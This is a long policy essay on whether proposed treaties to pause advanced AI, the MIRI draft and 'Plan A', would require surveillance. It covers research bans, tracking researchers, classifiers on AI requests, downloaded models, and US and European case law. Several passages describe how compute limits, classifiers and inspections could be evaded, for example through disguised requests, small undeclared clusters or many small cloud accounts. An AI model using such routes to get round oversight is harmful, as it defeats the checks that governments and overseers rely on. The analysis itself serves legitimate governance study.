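His tenfold rate measures the cost of using AI, but the hardware limit in the MIRI draft is mainly meant to prevent training. By the figures used earlier, the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls about fourfold a year, which is near the bottom of his range. The rules would still have to expand, though perhaps more slowly than he suggests.

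Hanson also considers rules that apply only to the most powerful AI at any given time, which could relax as older capabilities became common. He accepts that such rules might make sense if the strongest systems could keep weaker ones under control. But if the rules held the strongest systems back, more and more groups would catch up, and the regulator would have to cover them all. This is a serious problem for Plan A's years at the level of human experts, because the number of groups able to reach that ceiling would keep growing unless the plan also slowed the spread of better methods.

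Hanson and MIRI largely agree that if methods keep improving, a rule that holds capability constant must eventually cover ordinary computers. Hanson sees this as one reason to doubt that a pause is worth the risk, though he allows that a bad enough danger could justify one. MIRI would try to stop methods from improving by restricting research. That could keep inspectors away from people's computers, but governments would then have to find out what researchers were working on.

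## Would limits on research or use mean monitoring people?

Inspectors can count chips, but an idea for a better training method may exist only in someone's notebook or head. A treaty that restricts research therefore has to cover researchers as well as data centers. Restricting how people use finished models raises a similar problem, because the best evidence of what someone is doing with a model is what they type into it.

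### What the MIRI draft would ban

Article VIII of the MIRI draft lists five kinds of restricted research:

- Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- Distributed training methods that would let developers avoid monitored sites
- Approaches to AI other than machine learning, in which a program learns from data
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips
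- Faster or more efficient chip designs

Research on a particular use of AI, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal if it didn't also advance AI's general abilities. A division of the inspecting agency would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring, and could change those decisions later.

Governments would also have to stop people from helping with banned research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made this list long so that nobody could escape the ban by splitting a project among several countries. As written, though, the list could expose a professor to punishment for explaining a banned method to students.

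The authors say they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research", but they think it is necessary because better methods would steadily weaken the limits on compute. They also worry that somebody might find a radically different approach to AI that needs very few chips, which would make those limits irrelevant.

Chip inspections can't replace the research ban, because many useful experiments are small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers could have come up with about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, which is half of what the draft lets anyone keep undeclared. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so secret researchers would eventually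 need more chips to test their ideas at scale. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching those later tests than the original experiments.

### How governments would check on researchers

Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers working close to the forbidden areas and to punish violations. It would also give people a secure way to report a forbidden discovery they had made by accident. The draft suggests three further checks, mostly carried out by the United States and China:

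- **Interviews.** Officials would question people who had worked on restricted topics or were now working on something similar.
- **Monitoring.** Officials would keep track of the "employment status and whereabouts" of the same people.
- **Embedded auditors.** American and Chinese auditors would work inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI research companies.

Embedded auditors most resemble ordinary inspectors, since they watch an organization while it works. Interviews are more personal, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at chemical plants.

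Monitoring people's whereabouts goes further, because it continues after they leave work. It is meant to help detect secret projects. A government planning one would want the best researchers, and other countries might notice if dozens of them resigned and disappeared. But the draft doesn't specify what the monitoring would involve, which could range from a yearly form asking for an address and employer to constant phone tracking. It also sets no time limit, so officials could go on monitoring a researcher who had left AI years earlier.

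The draft cites as a precedent a center founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The center mainly offered them money and jobs, so it is a better precedent for paying AI researchers to do other work than for tracking them.

In a talk given before the draft came out, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also considered whether researchers could move abroad freely. Scher noted that the United States already tries hard to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting, and said governments could use similar methods with AI experts. Unlike intelligence officers, however, AI researchers did not accept such restrictions when they took their jobs.

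The interviews would be better at exposing secret projects run by companies than those run by governments. The researcher's own government may send an official to watch the interview, to prevent misconduct. If that government is running the secret project, the researcher would have to reveal it in front of the official.

Researchers would also have little control over what happened to their answers. Under Article IX, reports should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. But Article X requires the inspecting agency to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Anything a researcher said about colleagues, health or politics could reach both governments.

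In the 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 measures that could support a research ban, without endorsing all of them. They include:

- Software that records what researchers do on their work devices
- Secure workplaces where nobody may bring a personal phone
- Review of some research before publication
- Polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening
- Stings in which officials pretend to recruit for a secret project

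Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. Whistleblower programs intrude on few people, but intelligence gathering could mean intercepting researchers' messages and examining their finances. For known organizations, Scher prefers automated code review, which could report violations without showing inspectors the rest of the code. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

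### How many people would this affect?

The draft says that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but its notes also give figures for much larger groups. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how many full-time officials would be needed to interview everyone once a year, if each interview took two officials one day and each official worked 220 days a year.

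| Group | Estimated size | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| People one lab director would trust to build a leading model | Under 150 | 1 or 2 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | About 45 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | About 640 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | About 9,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | About 90,000 for every 10 million people |

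Scher and colleagues reached the figure of 5,000 by adding up the people credited on six leading models, which came to 2,708, and allowing for companies that don't publish credits.

Interviewing the first three groups would be practical. The IAEA's 848 safeguards staff would be more than enough to interview everyone who attends the conferences. Interviews with company staff would resemble the security checks many government employees already go through. Interviewing everyone with basic knowledge of AI would require a police force the size of a small army and mean questioning students and ordinary programmers.

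As the treaty is worded, the checks apply to anyone who has worked on a restricted topic or works in an "adjacent" area, not just to the smaller groups. Two of the five restricted topics concern chips, so the checks would cover many engineers at companies such as TSMC and Samsung. The authors suggest that governments could monitor the chip companies instead, which would be cheaper and involve far fewer people.

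Even a complete list of known experts would miss some relevant researchers. The draft acknowledges that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop an entirely new approach to AI. To find them, governments would have to search among people they had no particular reason to suspect. One of Scher's 28 measures is for intelligence agencies to look for unknown people and groups that might be doing forbidden research. Such a search is much closer to mass surveillance than interviewing the staff of a known company.

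Governments might not need to search that widely. Scher guesses informally that making the research illegal would reduce it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because investors would withdraw and most researchers would obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, a limit that would otherwise have to fall to the level of a gaming computer within three and a half years might not have to fall that far for at least 35 years. The guess may be wrong, and a few talented people could still make a large difference. But it suggests that cutting off money and jobs could stop most of the research. The more intrusive checks would mainly reassure a government that suspected its rival of running a secret project.

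### Is there any legal precedent?

Scher said at the 2025 talk that banning AI research was "only a little crazy", because governments already restrict other dangerous research. The draft's main example is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under this law, information on how to make nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government documents. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Sharing it could lead to prison or, if the person intended treason, death.

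American courts have never settled whether the government can constitutionally block the publication of technical information it considers dangerous. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

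Encryption is closer to AI, because it is mathematics and software that private companies and universities develop. Until 1996, US export rules classed encryption as a weapon, so publishing code where foreigners could read it might require a license. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rules, and an appeals court ruled that his code was protected speech. The court later withdrew its decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. As Scher acknowledged in the talk, neither case is a binding precedent.

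Both cases were mainly about publishing. The draft would also ban the research itself, including experiments that nobody intended to publish, so a court might treat it differently. Governments have found it easier to withhold funding than to ban research. In 2014 the United States stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but it did not make the experiments illegal.

The nuclear precedent also has a practical weakness. The 1946 law protected secrets that began in a government project and that few outsiders knew. Thousands of people already know how to train a large AI model, and much of the research is public, so a ban could slow new discoveries but couldn't erase existing knowledge.

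### Plan A would publish the research

Plan A would instead make companies publish their research, so a paper that would be illegal under the MIRI draft might be compulsory. The American and Chinese governments could still ban some lines of research. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous" research, and that anyone could check their reasons because the evidence would be public.

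Requiring companies to publish their methods would take less monitoring of individuals, since researchers could discuss their work openly and change jobs without arousing suspicion. Someone would still have to check whether a company was keeping its best methods secret, probably through auditors, whistleblowers or code reviews. Publication also helps anyone who wants to train a powerful model outside the rules, though this is less of a problem for Plan A than for the MIRI draft.

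Plan A is stricter about releasing models and would ban new open-weight ones. Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that this ban does restrict freedom but would not involve surveillance, because governments would only have to stop a few large companies from releasing new models, and nobody would search people's computers for existing ones. He also doubts that companies would keep giving models away if each one cost $10 billion to train, compared with more than $100 million for the latest open models in 2026.

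### Why use is harder to control than training

Both plans would let people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues thought this was safe because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warned that if this changed, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would require "more invasive measures".

Use is harder to control partly because it takes few chips. According to Peter Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He estimates that the best open-weight models are about one terabyte in size. Thirteen H100s can hold a model that size in memory, which leaves three for experiments within the draft's 16-chip limit. An AI researcher could therefore work on machines that nobody had to declare.

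Checks on human researchers would also matter less if AI could do most of the research. Officials can interview a few thousand experts, but anyone with a capable model and enough chips can run more copies of it. A secret project then wouldn't need to recruit the people whose whereabouts officials were monitoring.

### Does the 2025 assumption still hold?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems' abilities. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

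METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of AI tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

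These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

METR also reviewed models Anthropic had in July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

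Models still have clear weaknesses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later in November, reports METR's newest tests of public models. In one test, the models had to design new ways of testing AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A secret project would probably still need some human experts to decide what to work on.

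Anthropic also has skilled staff and huge numbers of chips for experiments, so METR's findings don't show that the same models could make much progress alone on 16 chips. But the draft made the broader assumption that using existing models would not substantially advance AI, and at Anthropic it now probably does. A treaty that began today and left the best models available without any checks on their use would have a serious gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, so the gap may grow.

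METR's visit also shows what an embedded auditor might do. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people learned a lot about Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, without monitoring the public or employees outside work. But Anthropic had invited the team, limited what it could see and decided what it could publish, so treaty auditors would need stronger rights.

### Two ways to control use

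Governments could check what people do with AI or restrict which models they can run. To check use, companies would run classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden research. Scher observes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. That is true when an AI works alone, but in an ordinary conversation the classifier also scans what the person wrote.

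A classifier would have to distinguish someone designing a better general-purpose model from a student improving a program that reads X-rays. If a service handles 100 million permitted conversations a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, it would flag 100,000 of them every day. Another program could recheck most of them, but people would probably read some. Determined users could also disguise their requests.

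The second option is to let chips run only approved models. Inspectors could enforce this with software that re-runs a sample of answers, without anyone reading the conversations. MIRI describes a 2026 demonstration in which a researcher reproduced a model's answers exactly by recording how its owner had set up the hardware and software.

An approved list would protect privacy better, but people might lose access to the most useful models. Many of the skills that make a model good at AI research also make it good at ordinary programming. Developers could try to remove only the dangerous skills, or train the model to refuse certain requests, but neither method is reliable yet, and testing can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Both options also depend on inspectors knowing about nearly all of the chips that could run a capable model.

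### Models that people have already downloaded

Companies can add classifiers to models they run themselves, but not to copies on other people's computers. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Most are probably useless for advanced AI research. But after Plan A came out in July 2026, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he expected open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's most capable models, within six to twelve months.

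If a model good enough to automate AI research were released this way, governments could not take it back. They could order websites to remove it, but people who had already downloaded it could keep copies on ordinary disks. Barnett says nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone, even if only one company had it, partly because training leaves copies on many chips.

Governments would then have to choose between accepting the risk and looking for the copies. Searching for copies would extend to private computers, the kind of enforcement critics fear most. Searching for chips that could run the model would be less intrusive, but the limit for undeclared clusters would have to fall well below 16 H100-equivalents. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would prevent the problem from growing after 2030, but it would not address models released before then, some of which could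 be very capable at the current pace.

### AI companies already monitor use

Many AI companies already use classifiers to detect forbidden requests, such as help with making biological weapons, and people sometimes read the conversations too. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Canada. According to an account Alexander quotes, OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier because of violent posts. About a dozen employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to explain when they would report users.

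Alexander argues that people who fear government monitoring of their chats already live with something close to it. The case partly supports him, since it shows that OpenAI's employees can read worrying conversations and consider reporting them. But the company was free to decide whether to report this one, and it chose not to.

Governments have begun to influence these checks. Alexander says the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards against those uses. A treaty could build on the same systems. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the list of forbidden uses, but would find it much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that they were checking everything.

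Each company now sets most of its own rules, and users who dislike them can switch to another service or run an open-weight model. If a treaty required classifiers on every capable model, users would have no unmonitored alternative. Companies might also have to keep records of conversations so that inspectors could test the classifiers.

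## Where does inspection become surveillance?

Officials already enter private property to look for fire hazards, unsafe machinery and stolen cars, and judges have spent decades deciding how far they may go. Their decisions help to sort the measures in an AI treaty, many of which fall somewhere between auditing a chip factory and reading the public's conversations. Five questions do most of the work:

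1. Does the measure watch a site or a person?
2. How many people does it affect?
3. Do officials have a specific reason for choosing them?
4. Does anyone see the content of private communication?
5. Can the people affected contest the search before somebody independent?

A measure is clearly inspection if it checks a few regulated sites for a stated reason, reveals no private messages and gives the owner a way to object. Mass surveillance covers people in general, even if nobody reads their messages. Targeted surveillance, in which officials follow a limited group of people, falls between the two.

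### What American courts let inspectors do

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials usually need a warrant from a judge to search private property. An AI treaty could not remove this protection, because American courts have accepted since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't override the Constitution.

Roland Camara, who rented the ground floor of a San Francisco apartment building, refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that he had the right to refuse. But it also ruled that the inspector could get a warrant without evidence that anything was wrong with Camara's rooms. The inspector needed only a reasonable plan for inspecting the area, based on facts such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last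 visit. On the same day, the Court extended the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle*, a case about an owner who had refused to let the fire department into a locked warehouse.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) began when a workplace-safety inspector arrived at a plumbing and electrical company in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant but could get one by showing that the agency had chosen the company under a neutral plan.

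A "specific reason" to inspect a site can be quite weak. An AI inspectorate could visit every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents or pick clusters at random, but it could not pick companies because their owners had criticized the president.

The government can even inspect some businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers searched a Brooklyn junkyard without one and found stolen cars. The Court allowed the search because the state closely regulated junkyards, and it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must tell owners what to expect and limit when, where and what inspectors may search.

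The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to have a neutral party review the demand first. It also noted that it had recognized only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining, and car junkyards.

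AI data centers might become the fifth closely regulated industry. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power could qualify without a long history of regulation. In *Patel*, it looked for a clear and significant risk to the public, and Congress might well find that training very powerful AI poses such a risk. But most data centers under a treaty would only run finished models for customers. A company that rents out chips resembles a hotel in that many of its most sensitive records are about its customers.

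### Records that follow people

Courts have become stricter about records that show how people live. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained 127 days of phone-company records that showed roughly where a robbery suspect had been. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search, which normally requires a warrant. One reason was that phone companies keep such records on everyone, not only on suspects.

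In June 2026, the Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google hand over location data for every phone within 150 meters of the bank, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google eventually gave them three names. The justices ruled that obtaining even this short period of location data was a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the unusual warrant was valid.

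The ruling offers some guidance on AI, although the case did not involve chatbots. The Supreme Court distinguished location data from bank records and dialed phone numbers, which people largely lose the right to keep private once a company has them. A chip renter's name and address look more like bank records. A conversation with a chatbot is closer to the emails and documents that, in the Court's view, people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

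The case also shows how quickly use of a new power can grow. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the data from its own computers to users' phones and told the Court it could no longer answer such requests. An AI company that stored no conversations would also be unable to hand them over.

### When an owner refuses to let inspectors in

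Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for making private companies obey a treaty. That law has a procedure for owners who refuse entry, which the MIRI draft lacks.

Officials must first ask the owner for consent, and the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant by explaining to a judge how they chose the plant. A challenge inspection involves an accusation, so they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a violation. The judge normally hears only the government's side. No country has requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so nobody has tested the stricter rule.

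A judge can approve a warrant within hours, so this procedure could fit the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for access. The standard of evidence is a bigger problem. The draft requires "credible information", and a tip from a foreign spy might satisfy two governments but not an American judge, especially if nobody would reveal the source. The judge could then block an inspection that Washington had already approved, and Beijing might see this as cheating.

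The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives governments no such right. Under an AI treaty, a similar exception could shield the secret military projects that other countries most want to find.

The MIRI draft is more intrusive than the Chemical Weapons Convention on one point. Chemical weapons inspectors may check trucks leaving a suspected site, but not people or their personal cars. The draft would let foreign officials inspect people and their cars too, presumably because a few AI chips fit in a backpack. In the United States, a court would probably want a reason to suspect someone before allowing officials to search their backpack.

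### A European standard

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights applied this protection to business premises, after French investigators raided 56 companies without a judge's permission.

The European Court of Human Rights' most useful ruling for an AI treaty is *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), about Britain's bulk interception of internet traffic. The court allowed bulk interception if an independent body approved each operation at the start and if the operation was supervised throughout and independently reviewed afterward. Britain's system fell short partly because a government minister approved the warrants.

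The judges also recognized that even automatic collection of messages interferes with privacy, and that the interference grows when software searches the messages and again when an analyst reads them. They doubted that records of who contacted whom were necessarily less revealing than the messages themselves.

### Applying the test

The table applies the five questions to measures that treaty supporters or researchers have discussed, assuming a country with independent courts. The last column is a judgment rather than a score.

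| Measure | What it watches | People affected | Specific reason? | Private content? | Can they contest it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of large buildings | Sites | Few in practice | No | No | No | Inspection |
| Chip registry | Equipment | Owners above a size limit | They hold regulated chips | No | Yes | Inspection |
| Power meters and slow network cables | Sites | Data center owners | They run a declared site | No | Yes | Inspection |
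| Challenge inspection | A site and people leaving it | Its owner and staff | Evidence of a violation | Possibly | If a warrant is required | Inspection |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Customers | Mostly companies | They rent many chips | No | Partly | Inspection, if the threshold is high |
| Software that re-runs a sample of answers | Sites, using people's questions | Potentially all users | No, the choice is random | Software sees some | Hardly, since users wouldn't know | Borderline |
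| Interviews with AI researchers | People | Thousands | Their skills | Possibly | Unclear | Borderline |
| Tracking researchers' whereabouts | People | Thousands | Their skills | No, but it reveals movements | Not under the draft | Targeted surveillance |
| Compulsory classifiers on all AI requests | Users | All users | No | Yes, by software and sometimes staff | Rarely | Mass surveillance |
| Network taps that give officials readable text | Users | All users | No | Yes | No | Mass surveillance |
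| Monitoring of internet traffic | People online | Nearly everyone | No | No, but it reveals contacts | No | Mass surveillance |

Most of the measures for finding and counting chips are inspection. The measures that go beyond inspection are mainly for controlling research or the use of finished models. A treaty that limited only hardware and large training runs could therefore avoid most of the measures in the lower half of the table, as long as its limits stayed well above the capacity of ordinary computers.

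If the limits fell too far, even a chip registry would list ordinary people as owners and their homes as sites. Inspectors would need warrants like the one Camara demanded, potentially for millions of addresses.

Satellite images do badly on two questions but still count as inspection, because a picture of a roof reveals little about the people inside the building. A more detailed camera that tracked individual cars would belong near the bottom of the table.

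### Hard cases

Some equipment can be used for both inspection and surveillance. Suppose inspectors attach a tap to a data center's cables and promise to measure only the amount of traffic. If the tap can also produce readable text, the public has to trust that nobody will switch that function on. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thought this would change little, since the US government can in theory already see conversations held on large companies' servers. Another replied that officials must now ask a company for specific records and have a good reason, or lie about having one. A tap would let them read the traffic without asking anyone. It is therefore safer to classify equipment by what it can do than to rely on officials' promises about its use.

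Re-running a sample of chatbot answers is harder to classify. Even if no person reads the users' questions, somebody has to store them, and under the European ruling that already interferes with privacy, though less than reading them would. The measure stays close to inspection if the sample is small, the company deletes it quickly, and no person can open it without a judge's approval. It becomes surveillance if officials can search the stored questions for any other purpose.

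Whether identity checks become surveillance depends on where governments set the threshold. A rule for customers who rent more than 16 H100-equivalents would affect few private individuals. But a developer could avoid it by opening many small accounts, which would give officials a reason to lower the threshold or to make cloud companies share their customer lists. If the rule covered everybody with a cloud account, it would resemble the checks banks already make on their customers. Many people accept those checks, even though they put the whole public under surveillance.

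Compulsory classifiers would differ from the ones AI companies already run because users could no longer switch to an unmonitored service. The critical essay on Plan A compares open-weight models to strong encryption, which few people seek out but which protects others too. As long as enough people use private services, using one doesn't look suspicious, and anyone who begins to fear the government can switch to one.

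Once a country bans certain AI research, interviewing a scientist about past work may amount to asking for a confession, a problem that chemical inspectors rarely face. Americans have a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, but the draft doesn't specify whether a researcher could decline to answer or bring a lawyer. An interview would be much like a workplace inspector's visit if researchers had both rights, but closer to an interrogation if they could lose their job or passport for refusing to answer.

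The line is clearer for tracking researchers. After *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, American police would normally need a warrant to follow a researcher through phone records, and being good at training models is not evidence of a crime. An annual form asking for a researcher's employer and home address would be much easier to defend.

The MIRI draft contains a way around this protection, probably by accident. American courts generally don't apply the Fourth Amendment to searches that a foreign government conducts on its own. If Chinese agents tracked an American scientist and reported the results to the treaty's inspecting agency, the agency would have to share the report with the U.S. government, because it may not withhold anything from either government. Each government could then receive information about its own citizens that it might not have been allowed to collect. A rule against using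 such reports at home would remove much of the temptation to exploit this gap.

### The same powers without independent courts

A warrant requirement can offer little protection, as it did in Russia. Russian law required the security service to get a court order before listening to phone calls. But it also made phone companies install equipment that gave the service direct access to their networks, and officers didn't have to show the companies the order. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this system did not adequately protect people from abuse. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022.

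China matters more for an AI treaty. Chinese police can approve their own searches. In 2017 the head of China's highest court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. China signed the main UN treaty on civil rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. That treaty forbids arbitrary interference with privacy.

In such a state, the last of the five questions always has the same answer, and the answers to the others depend on officials' restraint. A chip registry would add little to the Chinese government's power, because it can already demand a company's records. But a list of AI researchers with their addresses, jobs and travel plans would be much more dangerous. Officials could use the treaty as a reason to question a scientist they disliked for other reasons, and foreign governments might hesitate to object to something they had asked for.

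The draft gives little help to a scientist whom officials harass for political reasons. Only governments can bring a complaint. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, and then the American and Chinese members of the Executive Council decide. Neither a researcher nor a chip owner can appeal to anyone. The draft's definitions also put people accused of breaking the rules at a disadvantage, because any unauthorized AI development above the limits is treated as an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and forbids governments to punish them, but the harassed scientist may have nothing to report about AI.

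A complaints office could partly fill this gap, and the UN provides a precedent. In 2001 a UN committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. He could not effectively challenge the evidence. The European Union's highest court ruled in his favor in 2008, and the following year the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests to come off the list. A similar office in an AI treaty could hear complaints from researchers and chip owners, though it couldn't force China or the United States to obey.

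Where courts are weak, physical limits on inspection are more dependable than legal ones. A power meter can't reveal what a dissident typed, no matter who controls it. If the treaty had to use the same methods in both countries, it would make sense to choose ones that would be tolerable even if the less trustworthy government controlled them.

### Power without surveillance

A treaty could pass all five questions and still be dangerous. For example, whoever controls an off switch for a data center can threaten every business that depends on the chips, even though the switch doesn't monitor anyone.

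This is much of what worries Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who argued against a pause in 2023. They reasoned that keeping every country from building advanced AI would take an authority strong enough to overrule any of them. No outside power could then remove that authority if it became oppressive, so Belrose described the danger as permanent tyranny and ranked it among the worst humanity faces.

Barnett added two reasons to expect such powers to last. Governments often extend temporary bans. Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all its reactors. Political habits also outlast the governments that created them. Decades after reunification, voters in the former East Germany were still more likely to support socialist politicians. Barnett accepted that a global police state would be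 better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen, but he thought the evidence in 2023 fell well short of showing that one was.

#### Vetoes and private ownership

The MIRI draft does not create a world government. Its inspecting agency would have no army or intelligence service of its own and would rely on what member countries found. The Executive Council could dismiss the agency's head, who would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Either the United States or China could veto the agency's decisions, and the council could act only if both agreed.

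These vetoes are good protection against a runaway agency. They also protect the two strongest countries from each other, and make joint abuse unlikely for as long as the two remain rivals. They do much less for everyone else:

- The council can amend the treaty for every member once the United States and China agree.
- A country that objects may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.
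- Countries that never join would generally be unable to buy AI chips.
- Members may use cyberattacks or military force, as a last resort, against a project that appears to be aimed at superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues limit the use of force. A country that attacks must publicly explain its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary. But a council that needs unanimity can't condemn one of its own members. If the United States bombed a data center in a third country on weak evidence, the American member could block the finding.

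The vetoes also make the treaty hard to end. It has no expiry date, and both governments would have to agree to relax the limits, so one of them could keep the restrictions in place long after the danger had passed. The authors see this as a strength because nobody could easily weaken the treaty under short-term pressure. An expiry date would reduce Barnett's worry but not remove it, because members can extend a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

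Private ownership of the chips is a limited safeguard. Companies would keep their chips and profits, but the agency could order them to move the chips or switch them off, and the council might eventually be able to disable them remotely. The paper also mentions that the US government could use its power to buy private property compulsorily. Private ownership does keep officials from running the chips for their own purposes, and a government that can only stop AI has fewer ways to oppress people than one that can use millions of chips for spying or propaganda.

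Judging by the draft, the danger is that two governments would jointly control an essential technology and the other countries would have little say. This is more realistic than a single world tyrant, which seems unlikely.

#### Spreading compute among countries and companies

Plan A's supporters compare it with an AI race that one company wins. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that the winning company and its government might gradually merge, or that one might seize control of the other. In his view, anyone who rejects Plan A for concentrating power has to explain what else would prevent either outcome.

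Plan A's shared computing power and published research are meant to let other countries' companies catch up with the leaders. Alexander expects 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries to reach roughly the same level. Because AI would improve over a decade, courts and legislatures would also have time to write rules that protected their own authority. He wants the U.S. Congress to share control of the pace of AI development with the president.

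The commenter who saw little change in the US government's access to conversations also suggested that more developers would give the public real alternatives. In this view, companies with equally capable models would compete on privacy, and European governments would check one another's systems before trusting them with state secrets. The essay's author found little comfort in a choice among American, Chinese and European regulators.

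The weakness is that all these companies would depend on chips that the American and Chinese governments could shut down. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan explains in detail how each government could cripple the other's computing but gives almost no procedure for settling disagreements before either does so. The outcome of one dispute in the scenario depends on what most nations think, "weighted by bargaining clout".

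The author also doubts that the threat would work like nuclear deterrence. Governments have radar to show that missiles are in the air but no instrument to show that an AI project has become too dangerous, so a government might act on a disputed expert opinion. It might also use the switch in an unrelated quarrel, especially if its own economy relied less on AI.

A commenter objected more generally that any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version without the parts that spread it, and that the governments in charge would gain by choosing that version. A Plan A author replied that the same is true of every other plan on offer, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than one dictator. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show why Washington and Beijing would keep their promises to smaller countries once the off switches were in place.

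Breaking the promises later would be harder and more visible if the smaller countries received their chips and the companies published their research before anyone installed the switches. Neither obvious design for the switches is safe. If one government can shut down the other's chips on its own, it can also blackmail the other, and if both must agree, the switch is useless against whichever one is cheating, because that government can refuse.
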